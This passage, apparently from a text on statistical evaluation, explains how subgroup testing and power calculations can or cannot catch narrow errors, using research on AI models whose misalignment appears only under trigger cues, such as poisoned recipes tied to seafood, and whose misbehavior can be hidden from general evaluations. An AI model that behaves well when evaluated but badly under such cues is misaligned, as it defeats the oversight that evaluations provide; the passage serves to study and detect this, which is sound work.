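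A much wider search can still detect a large error. Suppose the analyst tests a million different groups of 100 choices, defined by combinations of recorded features, and one of them is the fund-manager questions. After correction for the million tests, a group's p-value must be below 0.00000005, which takes at least 78 choices of B out of 100. The fund-manager group reaches that count about 74 percent of the time. A group with a 0.6 probability of choosing B would almost never reach it. Like multicalibration, the search cannot cover a group that the recorded features do not define.

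### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Errors this narrow occur in trained systems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that behave well on typical evaluations but badly when a prompt contains cues from their training. In one experiment, the training recipes contained poisonous ingredients if and only if they also contained fish or seafood. Sorting such a model's recipes by cooking time would spread the fish recipes over every group, as in the example with the hours. The paper also finds that mixing harmful training data with harmless data can hide the resulting misbehavior without removing it.

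*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports rates that can be used in the calculation. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on examples of good behavior in one domain, such as privacy, and found that misaligned answers became more common in a matching evaluation. They also tested the models on other domains, such as gender equality after privacy training, and the increase appeared mainly where training and evaluation matched. After privacy training, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2 percent of the privacy questions. The main exception to the pattern was safety training, which also raised that model's rate on privacy questions, but only to 13 percent. The researchers warn that general alignment evaluations may miss an effect this localized.

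Suppose an analyst expects 2 percent of a model's answers to be misaligned on every topic, and 1 percent of the questions in a general evaluation are about privacy (both figures are made up). With 10,000 questions, the expected number of misaligned answers is 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the 100 privacy questions produce about 29 more misaligned answers than expected, the total shifts by two standard deviations, and a test of the overall rate has about 55 percent power. The power was only 9 percent in the portfolio example, because a rate near 50 percent varies much more by chance than one near 2 percent. With 1,000 questions, the power drops to about 10 percent.

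A separate test of the 100 privacy questions would compare about 31 misaligned answers with the two expected. The analyst can run it only if the evaluation includes privacy questions and labels them. If it includes none, no statistical test on its results can detect the problem.
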